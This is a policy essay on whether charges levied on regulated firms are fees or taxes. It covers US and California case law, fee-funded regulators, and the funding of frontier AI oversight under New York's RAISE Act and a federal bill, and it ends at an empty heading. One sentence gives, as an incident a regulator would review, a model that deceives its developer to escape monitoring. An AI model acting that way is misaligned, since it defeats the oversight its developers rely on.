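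Breyer's account of a fee includes the purpose that Douglas had associated with taxes. But Douglas had to decide what Congress had authorised an agency to charge, while Breyer had to decide which court could hear a complaint, so an agency can't rely on Breyer's opinion for authority to price risk. Even on Breyer's spectrum, the Connecticut example would count against a charge that raised hundreds of times what regulation cost, as a charge on sulphur dioxide set at the EPA's estimate of the harm might.

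### California's wider definition

California has come closer than the federal courts to accepting a fee based on harm. In 1978 its voters passed Proposition 13, which requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature for new state taxes but doesn't define "tax". Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Ruling Represents Big Win for State Water Board*, a commentary that welcomes the latest of the court decisions it covers, describes how courts and voters went on to define the term.

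The paint makers' case, *Sinclair Paint* (1997), concerned a charge on industries that had exposed Californians to lead. The money paid for treating people with lead poisoning. California's Supreme Court held that the state could impose a regulatory fee without a two-thirds vote if it met three conditions:

- The fee doesn't exceed the reasonable cost of the services it pays for.
- The state isn't using it to raise revenue for unrelated purposes.
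- The amount bears a reasonable relationship to the burdens that the payers' activities create.

The last condition resembles externality pricing because it concerns the burden a company puts on other people rather than the benefit it receives. Under *National Cable*, a paint maker could have objected that medical treatment did not benefit it, but in California it was enough to justify the charge that the company's products had made the treatment necessary.

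But the cost condition keeps the fee within the intermediate view. In the earlier chemical leak example, the state could have charged a fee for the $3 million clean-up under *Sinclair Paint*, but it would have needed a two-thirds vote to charge for the remaining $2 million of harm.

Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, made the rule stricter. It amended the state constitution to require a two-thirds vote for charges above the reasonable costs of a regulatory programme, and to make the government prove that a disputed charge is a fee. A new charge like the one on lead might not be upheld as a fee, since treating patients isn't an ordinary cost of regulation.

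In *California Building Industry Association v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2018), developers used both propositions to challenge the fees for permits to discharge waste and storm water. The court unanimously upheld the fees, finding that they stayed within the reasonable cost of the permit system and that the board had divided them reasonably among the payers. A fee doesn't need to match its costs precisely, but the state has to show a reasonable basis for how it divides those costs. The decision gives California agencies some freedom in choosing what to base a charge on. They could probably charge more for dirtier discharges that take more work to regulate, but they couldn't raise the total to match the damage to a river.

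California also prices pollution by selling permits. In 2017 a state appeals court rejected a Proposition 13 challenge to the state's cap-and-trade system, which requires companies to hold tradable permits for their greenhouse gas emissions.

Other states have been less accommodating than California. Scharff reports that courts in Missouri and Michigan struck down local fees for treating storm water, even though federal law required the treatment. Scharff proposes that state courts recognise a separate category of fee for charges roughly equal either to the harm being charged for or to what the government spends on reducing it. This would settle whether such charges are fees or taxes, but it would also let officials collect large sums without the votes that a tax requires. Scharff lists this among the proposal's problems, along with the difficulty of measuring the harm.

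### Could the EPA charge for carbon?

Elliott (2019), in *EPA's Existing Authority to Impose a Carbon "Tax"*, argues that Congress accidentally gave the EPA the authority to put a price on carbon when it passed a 1952 act. Supporters of a carbon price usually assume that it would require new legislation. As the EPA's general counsel from 1989 to 1991, Elliott wrote a legal opinion in 1990 that encouraged the agency to use tradable permits but warned that fees might be harder to justify. EPA lawyers came to treat the warning as a ban. Elliott now regrets the warning and admits that he knew almost nothing about the 1952 act when he wrote it.

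The argument is that a charge on greenhouse gas emissions is a user fee under the 1952 act, which lets an agency charge for a "thing of value". On this view, the federal government has clearly had the authority to restrict these emissions since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, so when it allows a company to emit them, it grants something valuable, the use of the public's air for waste disposal. The company pollutes voluntarily, and the government controls access to the air much as it controls access to the radio spectrum.

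Elliott concedes that a fee equal to the full harm from carbon emissions would exceed the government's cost of providing the benefit. But cost is only one of the considerations in the act, and Elliott thinks both the public interest and the value to the polluter support charging for the full harm. A cautious EPA could start by charging for the federal government's own costs from climate change, such as disaster relief and extra spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

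In some respects, a charge on carbon dioxide emissions fits the 1974 decisions quite well. A power station with a permit is an identifiable recipient, and its emissions can be measured in tons. The right to emit is also worth something to the station's owner, whereas the Federal Power Commission could not show a benefit to companies it hadn't dealt with all year.

The size of the fee is a much bigger problem. The value to a company of emitting a ton is what it saves by not preventing it, which may have little to do with the harm. Suppose each ton does $100 of harm, and one plant could avoid emitting a ton for $30 and another only for $400. A fee equal to the value received would be $30 for the first plant and $400 for the second, while an externality price would be $100 for both. Elliott relies on the act's reference to public policy to close this gap, but the U.S. Supreme Court warned that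 those words, read literally, would send an agency looking for revenue like a congressional committee.

Even the cautious version of the carbon fee faces a problem under *Skinner*. Medicare and disaster relief help patients and flood victims, so Congress would have to indicate clearly that polluters should pay for them. Elliott cites as precedent the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires whoever is responsible for a spill to repay the government's response costs. But Congress wrote that obligation into the statute, and it has not done so for a carbon fee.

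Elliott expects a carbon fee to raise billions of dollars a year for the Treasury, far more than the EPA would spend on administering it. On Breyer's spectrum, that surplus makes the fee look like a tax. Elliott thinks the EPA could keep what it needed for its programmes, but user charges normally go into the general fund.

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions since Elliott wrote have changed the argument, though neither involved pollution. *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) upheld charges on telecommunications companies that subsidise phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC divides the programme's expected spending by the companies' expected revenue to get the percentage of revenue each must pay. Congress set no numerical maximum and required only that the contributions be "sufficient" for the programme,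 which six justices read as a ceiling as well as a floor.

The majority called the line between fees and taxes a "morass". Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of charges for deposit insurance, which seem like fees because the insurance helps banks attract customers, but also like taxes because it benefits depositors and the wider public. The Court didn't have to draw the line, because Congress can delegate the power to impose either under the same test.

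Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others dissented, arguing that Congress itself normally has to set tax rates. They pointed out that the FCC's percentage had grown from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% without any change in the statute. The majority replied that a numerical limit might not restrain the agency, since Congress could cap the charge at $5 trillion and leave the agency free to charge any amount below that.

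The ruling gives Elliott one good argument that a future court could read the 1952 act more broadly. The Court read it narrowly in 1974 because it feared that delegating the power to tax might be unconstitutional, and that fear now has much less basis. But *Skinner* had already removed most of the constitutional concern while still requiring Congress to speak clearly, and *Consumers' Research* involved a statute that expressly ordered companies to contribute.

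The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes it harder for an agency to argue that a law written in general terms lets it impose charges. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency powers law that lets the president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the power to regulate something doesn't include the power to tax it, even as a means of regulation. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but, as the government conceded, can't tax it.

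By the same logic, the EPA's power to regulate emissions doesn't let it tax them. The 1952 act, unlike the emergency law, does expressly authorise charges, as Elliott could reply, but his whole case would then depend on an act that the Court limited in 1974. Roberts also wrote that he would expect Congress to use especially clear language to grant a power of such economic importance, though only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. A national carbon price would face the same objection.

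The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed a charge under looser wording at least once. In 1976 it let the president impose licence fees on imports under a trade law that authorised whatever action he deemed necessary to adjust imports. In 2026 it refused to extend that decision to an emergency law, partly because the trade law mentioned duties and the emergency law didn't. Elliott's full carbon fee would therefore probably fail. The EPA could much more safely charge a company for the staff time spent on its permit.

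### What a statute would need to say

Under the 1952 act, a federal agency can usually recover the cost of work it does for a particular applicant. The First Circuit cites a 1979 ruling that upheld Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges for environmental reviews, uncontested hearings and support for licensing. To spread the rest of its budget across an industry, an agency needs a clearer statute, such as the one behind the commission's annual fees. To charge for harm, it generally needs a statute that bases the charge on harm, and some states also require a two-thirds vote.

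Congress wouldn't have to calculate the charge itself. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the president adjusted import duties to equal the difference between domestic and foreign production costs, after an expert commission had investigated both. A law could similarly charge each plant for its expected harm, minus its expected liability, and leave a regulator to estimate both. Courts would probably find that instruction clear enough, although the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* might want Congress to set the rate.

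## Whether fee funding changes how a regulator behaves

When a statute lets an agency bill the firms it regulates, those firms pay their inspectors' salaries. Critics expect this to make the agency lenient, because it depends on the companies it polices, or wasteful, because it can pass its costs on to them. DeMuth and Greve (2016) add that agencies which raise their own money escape Congress's control over spending. Defenders think fees give a regulator enough staff to do its job and spare it a yearly fight over its budget.

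There is little systematic data on whether fee funding changes how regulators behave. DeMuth and Greve note that neither the Treasury nor Congress publishes full accounts of what agencies raise and how they use it, and they call their own paper sketchy. Critics raise different problems, which need different evidence. An agency might be lenient with firms that could take their fees to another regulator, rush decisions to meet deadlines it accepted in return for the fees, or let its costs grow because the people who control the budget don't have to pay them.

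### Banks that can change regulators

A US bank can operate under a state or a federal charter, and it pays supervisory fees to whichever government granted the charter. A state banking department known for being strict could therefore lose banks and their fees. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) uses evidence from banking to study how funding affects regulators. An unusual rule in banking also allows a direct comparison of strict and lenient supervisors.

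Under this rule, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank at fixed intervals. Neither can choose to visit when the bank is doing well, so a consistent gap between their ratings probably reflects a difference between the supervisors rather than a change in the bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. According to *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary of an earlier version of the study, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower returns after federal examinations. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures.

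Fees may not explain the gap. According to the 2012 summary, the researchers partly blamed the state departments' dependence on fees from banks. But *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, by Seru, one of those researchers, points to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in resources. It finds no support for the idea that supervisors were corrupt or hoping for jobs at the banks. A supervisor who spares a bank because closing it would hurt local borrowers would presumably do the same if taxpayers funded the supervisor's salary.

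The supervisors also differ in what they stand to lose. The FDIC, one of the federal supervisors, insures banks with either a state or federal charter, so a bank that changes charter still pays it premiums. If the bank fails, the FDIC has to protect the depositors, while a state banking department loses only the bank's fees. Banks fund both agencies, so a regulator's behavior may depend less on whether the industry pays it than on what would make those payments stop.

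Hirtle and Kovner's broader review, *Bank Supervision* (2020), describes the evidence on supervisors' career incentives as mixed. It adds that recent work suggests capture, in which supervisors adopt the bank's point of view, may not play a large role in the United States or Europe. Hirtle and Kovner both work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which itself supervises banks.

These results carry over only partly to a national safety regulator, which usually has no rival. A company that can't choose another regulator could still threaten to move abroad or ask legislators to give its oversight to a friendlier agency. Such threats matter more to an agency with only a few large companies to bill, such as New York's AI office. Suppose five companies each pay $6 million to fund a $30 million regulator. If one leaves and the fee stays the same, the regulator loses a fifth of its income. If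 the law lets it bill the remaining four for the whole budget, it loses no income, but those companies have a reason to complain about their higher fees.

### Deadlines that come with the money

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers, and the agency sets target dates for its decisions. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the target for priority drugs at 6 months. Critics charged that the law made the FDA too dependent on the companies whose drugs it reviews, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

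KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines had made approvals less reliable. They used approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and looked for changes in these after the deadlines began. Drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that received more time and scrutiny.

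FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal that published it. The researchers corrected some errors but stood by their conclusion. Carpenter found a similar pattern with other colleagues in 2012.

The pattern has at least two explanations. The deadline may have led reviewers to approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer. Or difficult applications may have taken all the available time, and those drugs might have caused more problems even without a deadline. Comparing early and late approvals can't fully separate these explanations. Faster review also had a benefit, because patients who needed the new drugs got them sooner.

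The study is better evidence about deadlines than about fees, because the temptation comes from the target dates, however the agency is funded. The number of companies paying hardly matters either, so this result applies more easily to a regulator with a few large payers than the banking results do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could face similar pressure when it adds fixed deadlines to its fee caps.

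The problem would be harder to detect in a small industry. Carpenter and colleagues studied half a century of approvals, but a regulator that reviews five applications a year might never have enough cases to show that its late approvals were worse.

### Costs that somebody else pays

An agency that recovers its budget from licensees has less reason to economise than a company that could lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Legislators may also look less closely at spending that doesn't add to the deficit. Licensees have more reason to scrutinise the spending when fewer of them share the bill. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wasted $1 million and spread it over its roughly 2,200 users of radioactive materials, each would pay about $455, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If five companies shared it, each would pay $200,000.

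A regulator with a few large payers is therefore less likely to get away with an inflated budget. The greater danger is probably that the payers persuade legislators to cut inspections along with the waste. But payers don't always want a smaller budget. Iowa DNR's *Air Quality Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Budget* (2026) describes yearly meetings at which interested parties can comment on the state air regulator's spending. The regulator's fees had been at their legal maximum since 2015, and in 2025 the participants worked with it to raise the maximum so it could maintain its services.

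The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recent record supports neither side very well. Despite its fee funding, the NRC hired 17 people and lost 289 in the first half of fiscal 2026. It billed $86.3 million in service fees over those six months, compared with $213.4 million in all of fiscal 2025. Annual fees make up for a shortfall in service fees.

The Commission lost 289 people in six months, so it isn't padding its payroll, but it has been slow to act on recommendations. The Government Accountability Office's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the Commission had nine priority recommendations in May 2025 and hadn't implemented any of them a year later. The office has since added two more. The recommendations cover the security of radioactive sources, the use of risk information in decisions and the licensing of advanced reactors. This slow progress is a reason for concern about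 the Commission, but the office doesn't attribute it to fee funding, and tax-funded agencies can be slow too.

Defenders of fees have better evidence that a regulator's resources matter. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend estimate that if US bank supervisors had had their 2014 resources in 2007, just before the financial crisis, 10% fewer banks would have become distressed. Hirtle and Kovner describe several studies of what happened when an agency closed a regional office and reassigned its banks to supervisors farther away. The banks generally took more risk and became less profitable. Another study used a change in the size threshold that determines how often supervisors examine a bank, and found that banks examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits.

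These studies measure the effects of supervision, and a tax-funded supervisor with the same staff would presumably achieve as much. The results still count in favour of fees if the fees pay for inspectors whom legislators wouldn't otherwise fund.

### When safer firms shrink the budget

A regulator that kept the proceeds of an externality-pricing charge would have a different problem, because its income would fall as plants became safer. The three invented plants each cause $20 million of expected harm a year, so they would pay $60 million in total to a regulator that needs $30 million. Now suppose all three become four times safer. The regulator's income falls to $15 million, but it still has three plants to inspect, and its inspections may be the reason they became safer. If it dismisses half its staff, the risk may rise again, which would also raise its income.

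A charge based on risk would also raise money at the wrong times. A new plant needs the most review before it opens, when it poses no risk to its neighbours and would pay nothing. After an accident, the wrecked plant may stop paying just as the investigation begins.

The regulator would also gain from high estimates of risk. If it decided that each plant's yearly chance of an accident was 1 in 900 rather than 1 in 1,000, its income would rise by about $6.7 million. Nobody could tell from the accident record which figure was right. This would matter even if the staff were honest, because experts often have to choose between two defensible estimates, and here the agency's payroll would depend on their choice.

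Air pollution permits show how the first problem develops. Their fees recover costs, but when a state charges by the ton, its income drops as emissions fall, until officials raise the rate. The regulator's work doesn't shrink proportionally, because a large refinery or chemical plant can have hundreds or even thousands of places where pollution escapes, and its permit needs renewing every five years whether it emits 4,000 tons or 400.

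The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced EPA Oversight Needed to Address Risks From Declining Clean Air Act* (2014) examined nine of the country's largest permitting authorities from 2008 to 2012. Their annual fee income fell short of their costs in 62% of cases, and the total shortfall was $69 million on spending of $672 million. Four of the nine used non-fee money for their permitting programmes or said they could, which federal rules forbid. The National Association of Clean Air Agencies (2015) blamed such shortfalls on emission cuts at major facilities, which the Clean Air Act was meant to achieve.

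In the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Title V Program Needs to Address Ongoing Fee Issues* (2022), nine of the EPA's ten regional offices named declining revenue as a key challenge for permitting authorities. The auditors warned of permit backlogs and staffing problems, and judged that the EPA's plan for dealing with the decline was inadequate. The EPA (2025) found that falling emissions and rising costs could make Missouri's permit programme insolvent, and the state has raised and restructured its fees.

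Iowa's budget shows the gap and an attempt to close it. The figures are for the account that receives the per-ton fee and pays for monitoring, inspections and rule-writing.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 (revised) | Fiscal 2027 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons subject to the fee | 78,251 | 70,413 | 75,000 |
| Rate per ton | $70 | $70 | $72 |
| Income from the per-ton fee | $5.49m | $4.93m | $5.40m |
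| Income from a flat fee per plant | None | None | $1.33m |
| Spending | $5.70m | $6.51m | $6.97m |

Emissions and income both fell by 10% in fiscal 2026 while planned spending rose by 14%, and reserves covered the difference. The air quality bureau was also holding eight jobs vacant until it knew more about its federal funding and the new fees were in place. Its main remedy is a flat fee of $5,000 a plant, which will supply about a fifth of the fee income in this account. Plants won't reduce that part of their bill by polluting less, but the state will still be able to pay for inspections when they do.

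Tax funding isn't always steadier than fee funding. Colorado's air regulator had more work but less money from the state's general fund during a budget shortfall that lasted several years. The Sum & Substance's *Commission approves significant increases in fees for emissions producers* reports that the state raised permit-processing fees by 127% and the main per-ton fees by 95% to make the programme self-sufficient. Those increases may restore the programme's income for now, but revenue from the per-ton fees will shrink again if emissions fall.

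Rhode Island DEM and West Virginia DEP avoid the shortfall by recalculating their rates from their budgets. West Virginia raised its rate by 20% in fiscal 2026, from $25.49 a ton the year before. The harm from a ton of pollution is unlikely to have risen by as much. A state can't use one rate both to price that harm and to match its income to its workload.

### Keeping the charge out of the regulator's budget

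A government can avoid this choice by collecting two payments. A cost-recovery fee, or an appropriation from taxes, would fund the regulator. The externality charge would go to the treasury or back to the industry, as Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge does. In the invented example, each plant would owe a $10 million fee and a $20 million charge. If all three became four times safer, each plant's charge would fall to $5 million, but the regulator would still receive its $30 million in fees.

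The regulator could then estimate the risk without affecting its own budget. Officials could set the charge at their best estimate of the harm, even if it raised almost nothing or far more than the regulator could sensibly spend.

Even with separation, the regulator could fear losing firms if they paid its costs, and it would depend on legislators each year if taxpayers did. Deadlines would create the same pressure under either arrangement.

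It would also give legislators an interest in the proceeds. According to the 2022 audit, some state legislatures had used surplus air permit fees for other purposes, such as closing a budget deficit, even though the law reserves the money for the permit programme. A legislature that came to rely on $60 million a year from three dangerous plants might be slow to welcome safety improvements that would reduce that revenue. Refunding the money to the industry would largely remove that temptation.

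## What frontier AI laws and bills charge developers for

New York's frontier AI law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It makes large AI developers pay for the state office that oversees them, but does not charge them for the harm their models might do. A federal bill drafted in July 2026 would charge developers only the cost of keeping a register of them.

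Both charges are cost-recovery fees. They are easy to mistake for a price on risk, because they fall on companies whose models lawmakers think could cause a catastrophe, or for a licence fee, because a company has to pay before it can operate.

### Paying for New York's AI office

The RAISE Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small AI laboratory owned by a big company can qualify.

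Section 1428(1) bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid "the required share". The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model changes owner.

The act requires registration, although its ban on operating without it resembles a licensing rule. The state has no power under the act to reject a statement because the model is dangerous, so a developer with such a model can still register if its paperwork is accurate. The state then adds the developer's name to a public list.

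Section 1428(4) requires the state's Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers a fee, "in pro rata shares", to cover the operating expenses of administering the obligations in the same article, including indirect costs. The department's spending therefore determines the total.

The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the payment as covering the cost of administering the disclosure obligations. The statute's wording is broader, because "this article" means the whole RAISE Act. The office must also review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. About every three months, it receives developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. It can also write rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report.

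One employee could probably keep a list of a few companies, but judging whether a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring takes engineers. The size of the charge could therefore depend heavily on which of these tasks it covers.

Large developers will also pay for some of the office's work on smaller companies. A start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns only $100 million a year must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the office must review the report, but the start-up pays no fee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also charges small firms less, but taxpayers make up the difference.

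It is less clear whether developers will pay for enforcement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit in November to pursue violations of the act and other AI safety laws. The fee probably doesn't cover the unit, because the unit belongs to a different part of state government and enforces the obligations rather than administering them. But a department that wanted to include some of the unit's costs could cite the statute's reference to "all direct and indirect costs".

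The act's penalties don't put a price on harm either. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The violations are failures to file, publish or report what the act requires, misleading statements, and failures by developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Causing harm is not itself a violation, so a developer that followed its framework and reported the incident on time would owe no penalty under the act even if its model did $2 billion of damage. Victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law, which the act leaves in place.

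After a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct a false one, plus "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The wording is unclear about whether that amount is the unpaid share or a penalty on top of it. A developer that didn't file for a year could therefore owe $365,000 plus either one or two times its share.

### What "pro rata" leaves open

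"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the New York State Senate's text doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The department could divide the cost equally among developers. It could also base the shares on revenue, which the act already uses to decide which developers are large. Using the number of frontier models or hours of staff time would match the shares more closely to the office's workload.

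The computing power used to train a model would come closest to measuring its hazard, since more capable models have generally needed more of it. It would still be a poor measure, because two models trained with the same computing power can have very different safeguards. Even a perfect measure of hazard would only determine how developers split the office's budget, just as the plants in the invented example split a fixed bill according to accident risk.

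The act also does not specify how often the department will send bills, what a developer owes if it crosses the revenue threshold partway through a billing period, or who pays for work done before the act takes effect. Some of that work has already happened. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office hired a deputy director, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September.

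Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act lets the office write rules to implement it, which could include a formula for the shares. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register. EconoTimes mentioned the assessments a week after the portal opened but gave no formula. If the office hasn't chosen one, developers are registering before they can calculate what they will owe.

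### How Britain and the EU divide similar bills

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, recovers the cost of its online safety work by charging companies a percentage of their worldwide revenue from the services it regulates, if that revenue is at least £250 million. New York could easily copy this arrangement, because it already needs to know developers' revenue to decide which developers its law covers.

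The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It divides the cost mainly by number of users, but no company's fee can exceed 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. A platform that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and profitable platforms cover its share.

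A fee cap based on profit would work badly for AI. A developer can earn billions of dollars in revenue and still lose money because it spends even more on computing. It would pay nothing under the EU's cap, although its models might take up more of the regulator's time than any other developer's.

Meta and TikTok challenged their EU fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court accepted that the Commission could charge the companies. It annulled the decisions because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in decisions for individual companies, when the law required a general rule adopted through a more formal procedure. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

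The judgment is not binding in New York, but a developer there could make a similar argument if the formula first appeared in its invoice. The department could reduce that risk by adopting the formula as a regulation before it charges anyone.

### A $10 million office and five developers

Suppose that New York's office costs $10 million a year and that five developers qualify. The table compares three ways to divide that cost, using invented companies and revenues.

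| Developer | Yearly revenue | Frontier models | Equal shares | By revenue | By number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Just over $500m | 1 | $2m | $12,500 | $500,000 |
| B | $2bn | 1 | $2m | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $7.5bn | 3 | $2m | $187,500 | $1.5m |
| D | $40bn | 5 | $2m | $1m | $2.5m |
| E | $350bn | 10 | $2m | $8.75m | $5m |

Developer A is right at the $500 million threshold. An equal share would take 0.4% of its revenue, compared with less than 0.001% of E's. Even 0.4% is unlikely to decide whether a company trains a frontier model, but equal shares would create an awkward jump at the threshold. A developer whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe $2 million, as much as the added revenue. If the state divided the cost in proportion to revenue, the same developer would owe about $12,500.

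Splitting the office's costs by revenue makes it depend on E for seven-eighths of its funding. If E stopped operating frontier models in New York and the office's costs didn't change, the other four would cover the whole $10 million. A's bill would rise from $12,500 to $100,000 and D's from $1 million to $8 million. Under equal shares, each of the four would owe $2.5 million instead of $2 million.

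Basing charges on the number of models would reflect the office's workload more closely than basing them on dollar amounts. It would also give developers a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one, and the office would have to decide which models were new.

As with the invented plants, none of these formulas gives a developer much reason to be careful. If C's safeguards prevented incidents that would have taken $200,000 of staff time to review, the total bill would fall by $200,000, but C's equal share would fall by only $40,000. The other four developers would save the remaining $160,000.

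### The federal bill's narrower fee

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Jay Obernolte, resembles New York's RAISE Act in many details. Under the text dated 22 July 2026, a large frontier developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would contain nearly the same information as New York's, but developers would have to renew it every year. The penalty would be higher, at $10,000 a day for failing to file, giving false information or paying late.

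The fee itself covers far less. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to collect fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", 4(k), which deals only with registration. Fees would therefore pay for processing the statements and publishing a list of the companies that had filed them, but not for writing safety rules or reviewing incident reports, which are also the Under Secretary's job. The bill has no other fee, so taxpayers would presumably fund the rest.

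If the register needed three employees at $200,000 each, including overhead, it would cost $600,000, or $120,000 for each of five developers sharing it equally. In the New York example, where the fee covers the whole office, an equal share was $2 million.

The federal bill also differs in defining a large frontier developer as a company that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. This covers developers that spend heavily before they earn much. A company with $60 million in revenue over three years would be far below New York's threshold, but it would qualify under the federal bill if it had spent enough. A $120,000 fee would be 0.6% of its average yearly revenue of $20 million, whereas a $2 million share of the cost of a $10 million office would be 10%. The narrow fee therefore makes the low revenue threshold easier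 to justify.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, and would have to set them to cover developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude others. Risk would therefore help determine which developers pay, but not how much they pay.

The four questions give similar answers for both fees.

| | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the total? | Cost of administering the whole act | Cost of running the register |
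| What is the charge base? | Unspecified, beyond "pro rata" | Unspecified |
| Does a safer developer pay less? | No, except for its part of any saving in staff time | No |
| What is the money for? | The state's costs under the act | The cost of the register |

The bill doesn't specify an account for the fees, so under the general federal rule they would go to the Treasury. The Under Secretary would then need funding from Congress even to run the register.

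California's legislators considered a fee closer to New York's. Drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers for the reasonable cost of its work, including a fee when they submitted safety certifications. California's courts had already set the same reasonable-cost limit on regulatory fees. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

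### Licences for verifiers, registration for developers

Developers' costs under the U.S. House of Representatives bill would come mostly from hiring independent reviewers, not from government charges. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and to report at least every six months.

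The verifier's fees could track risk more closely than the registration fee does. Verifiers would decide how often to report based partly on how severe a developer's risks were and how quickly they were changing, so a developer with more dangerous models would probably need and pay for more assessments. But it would be paying for the verifier's hours, much as a reactor owner pays for a licence review, and the amount could be far from the expected harm.

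The bill comes close to requiring an estimate of expected harm, because verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. But the bill uses this judgment to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Two developers that met the standard could owe the same registration fee even if one posed ten times the risk of the other.

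Verifiers are the only companies that would need a licence under the bill. Before granting one, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing models. The Under Secretary could also revoke the licence. Yet the bill charges verifiers no fee for the application or the licence, and its only fee is for developers, who register but don't need a licence.

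Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could still suspend work on a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order. Unlike a company that needed a licence, a developer would not have to wait for permission and could carry on until the government found a reason to intervene.

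If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier could lose its client to a more lenient one, much as a strict regulator can lose banks that are free to switch. To guard against this, the bill requires rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and sources of funding, and lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short of the standard. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

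Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers to be strict. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A lenient verifier would therefore have more to fear from losing its licence, but that might not happen until a model it had approved had done serious damage.

Congress could keep developers from shopping for a lenient verifier by having the Under Secretary assign one to each developer and recover the cost through a service fee. The developer would still pay for the assessment but couldn't reward a favourable result with more business. However, verifiers would have less reason to compete on price or quality.

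### What federal action would do to New York's fee

The federal bill could also shrink New York's fee. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Much of what the RAISE Act requires falls under these subjects. The ban might not reach the RAISE Act, however, because a court could decide that obligations already in force aren't "new".

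If the ban did apply, New York's office would have much less to administer, and the amount it could recover from developers would fall with its workload, even though the models would be as risky as before. A lawsuit could have a similar effect. Spangler notes that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Federal preemption could also change who pays for oversight. New York makes large developers cover the cost of reviewing incident reports, while under the federal bill taxpayers would pay for the same work. A developer could therefore pay less for government oversight even if the federal government supervised it more closely than New York had.

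## Whether a licence fee could price the risk of frontier AI

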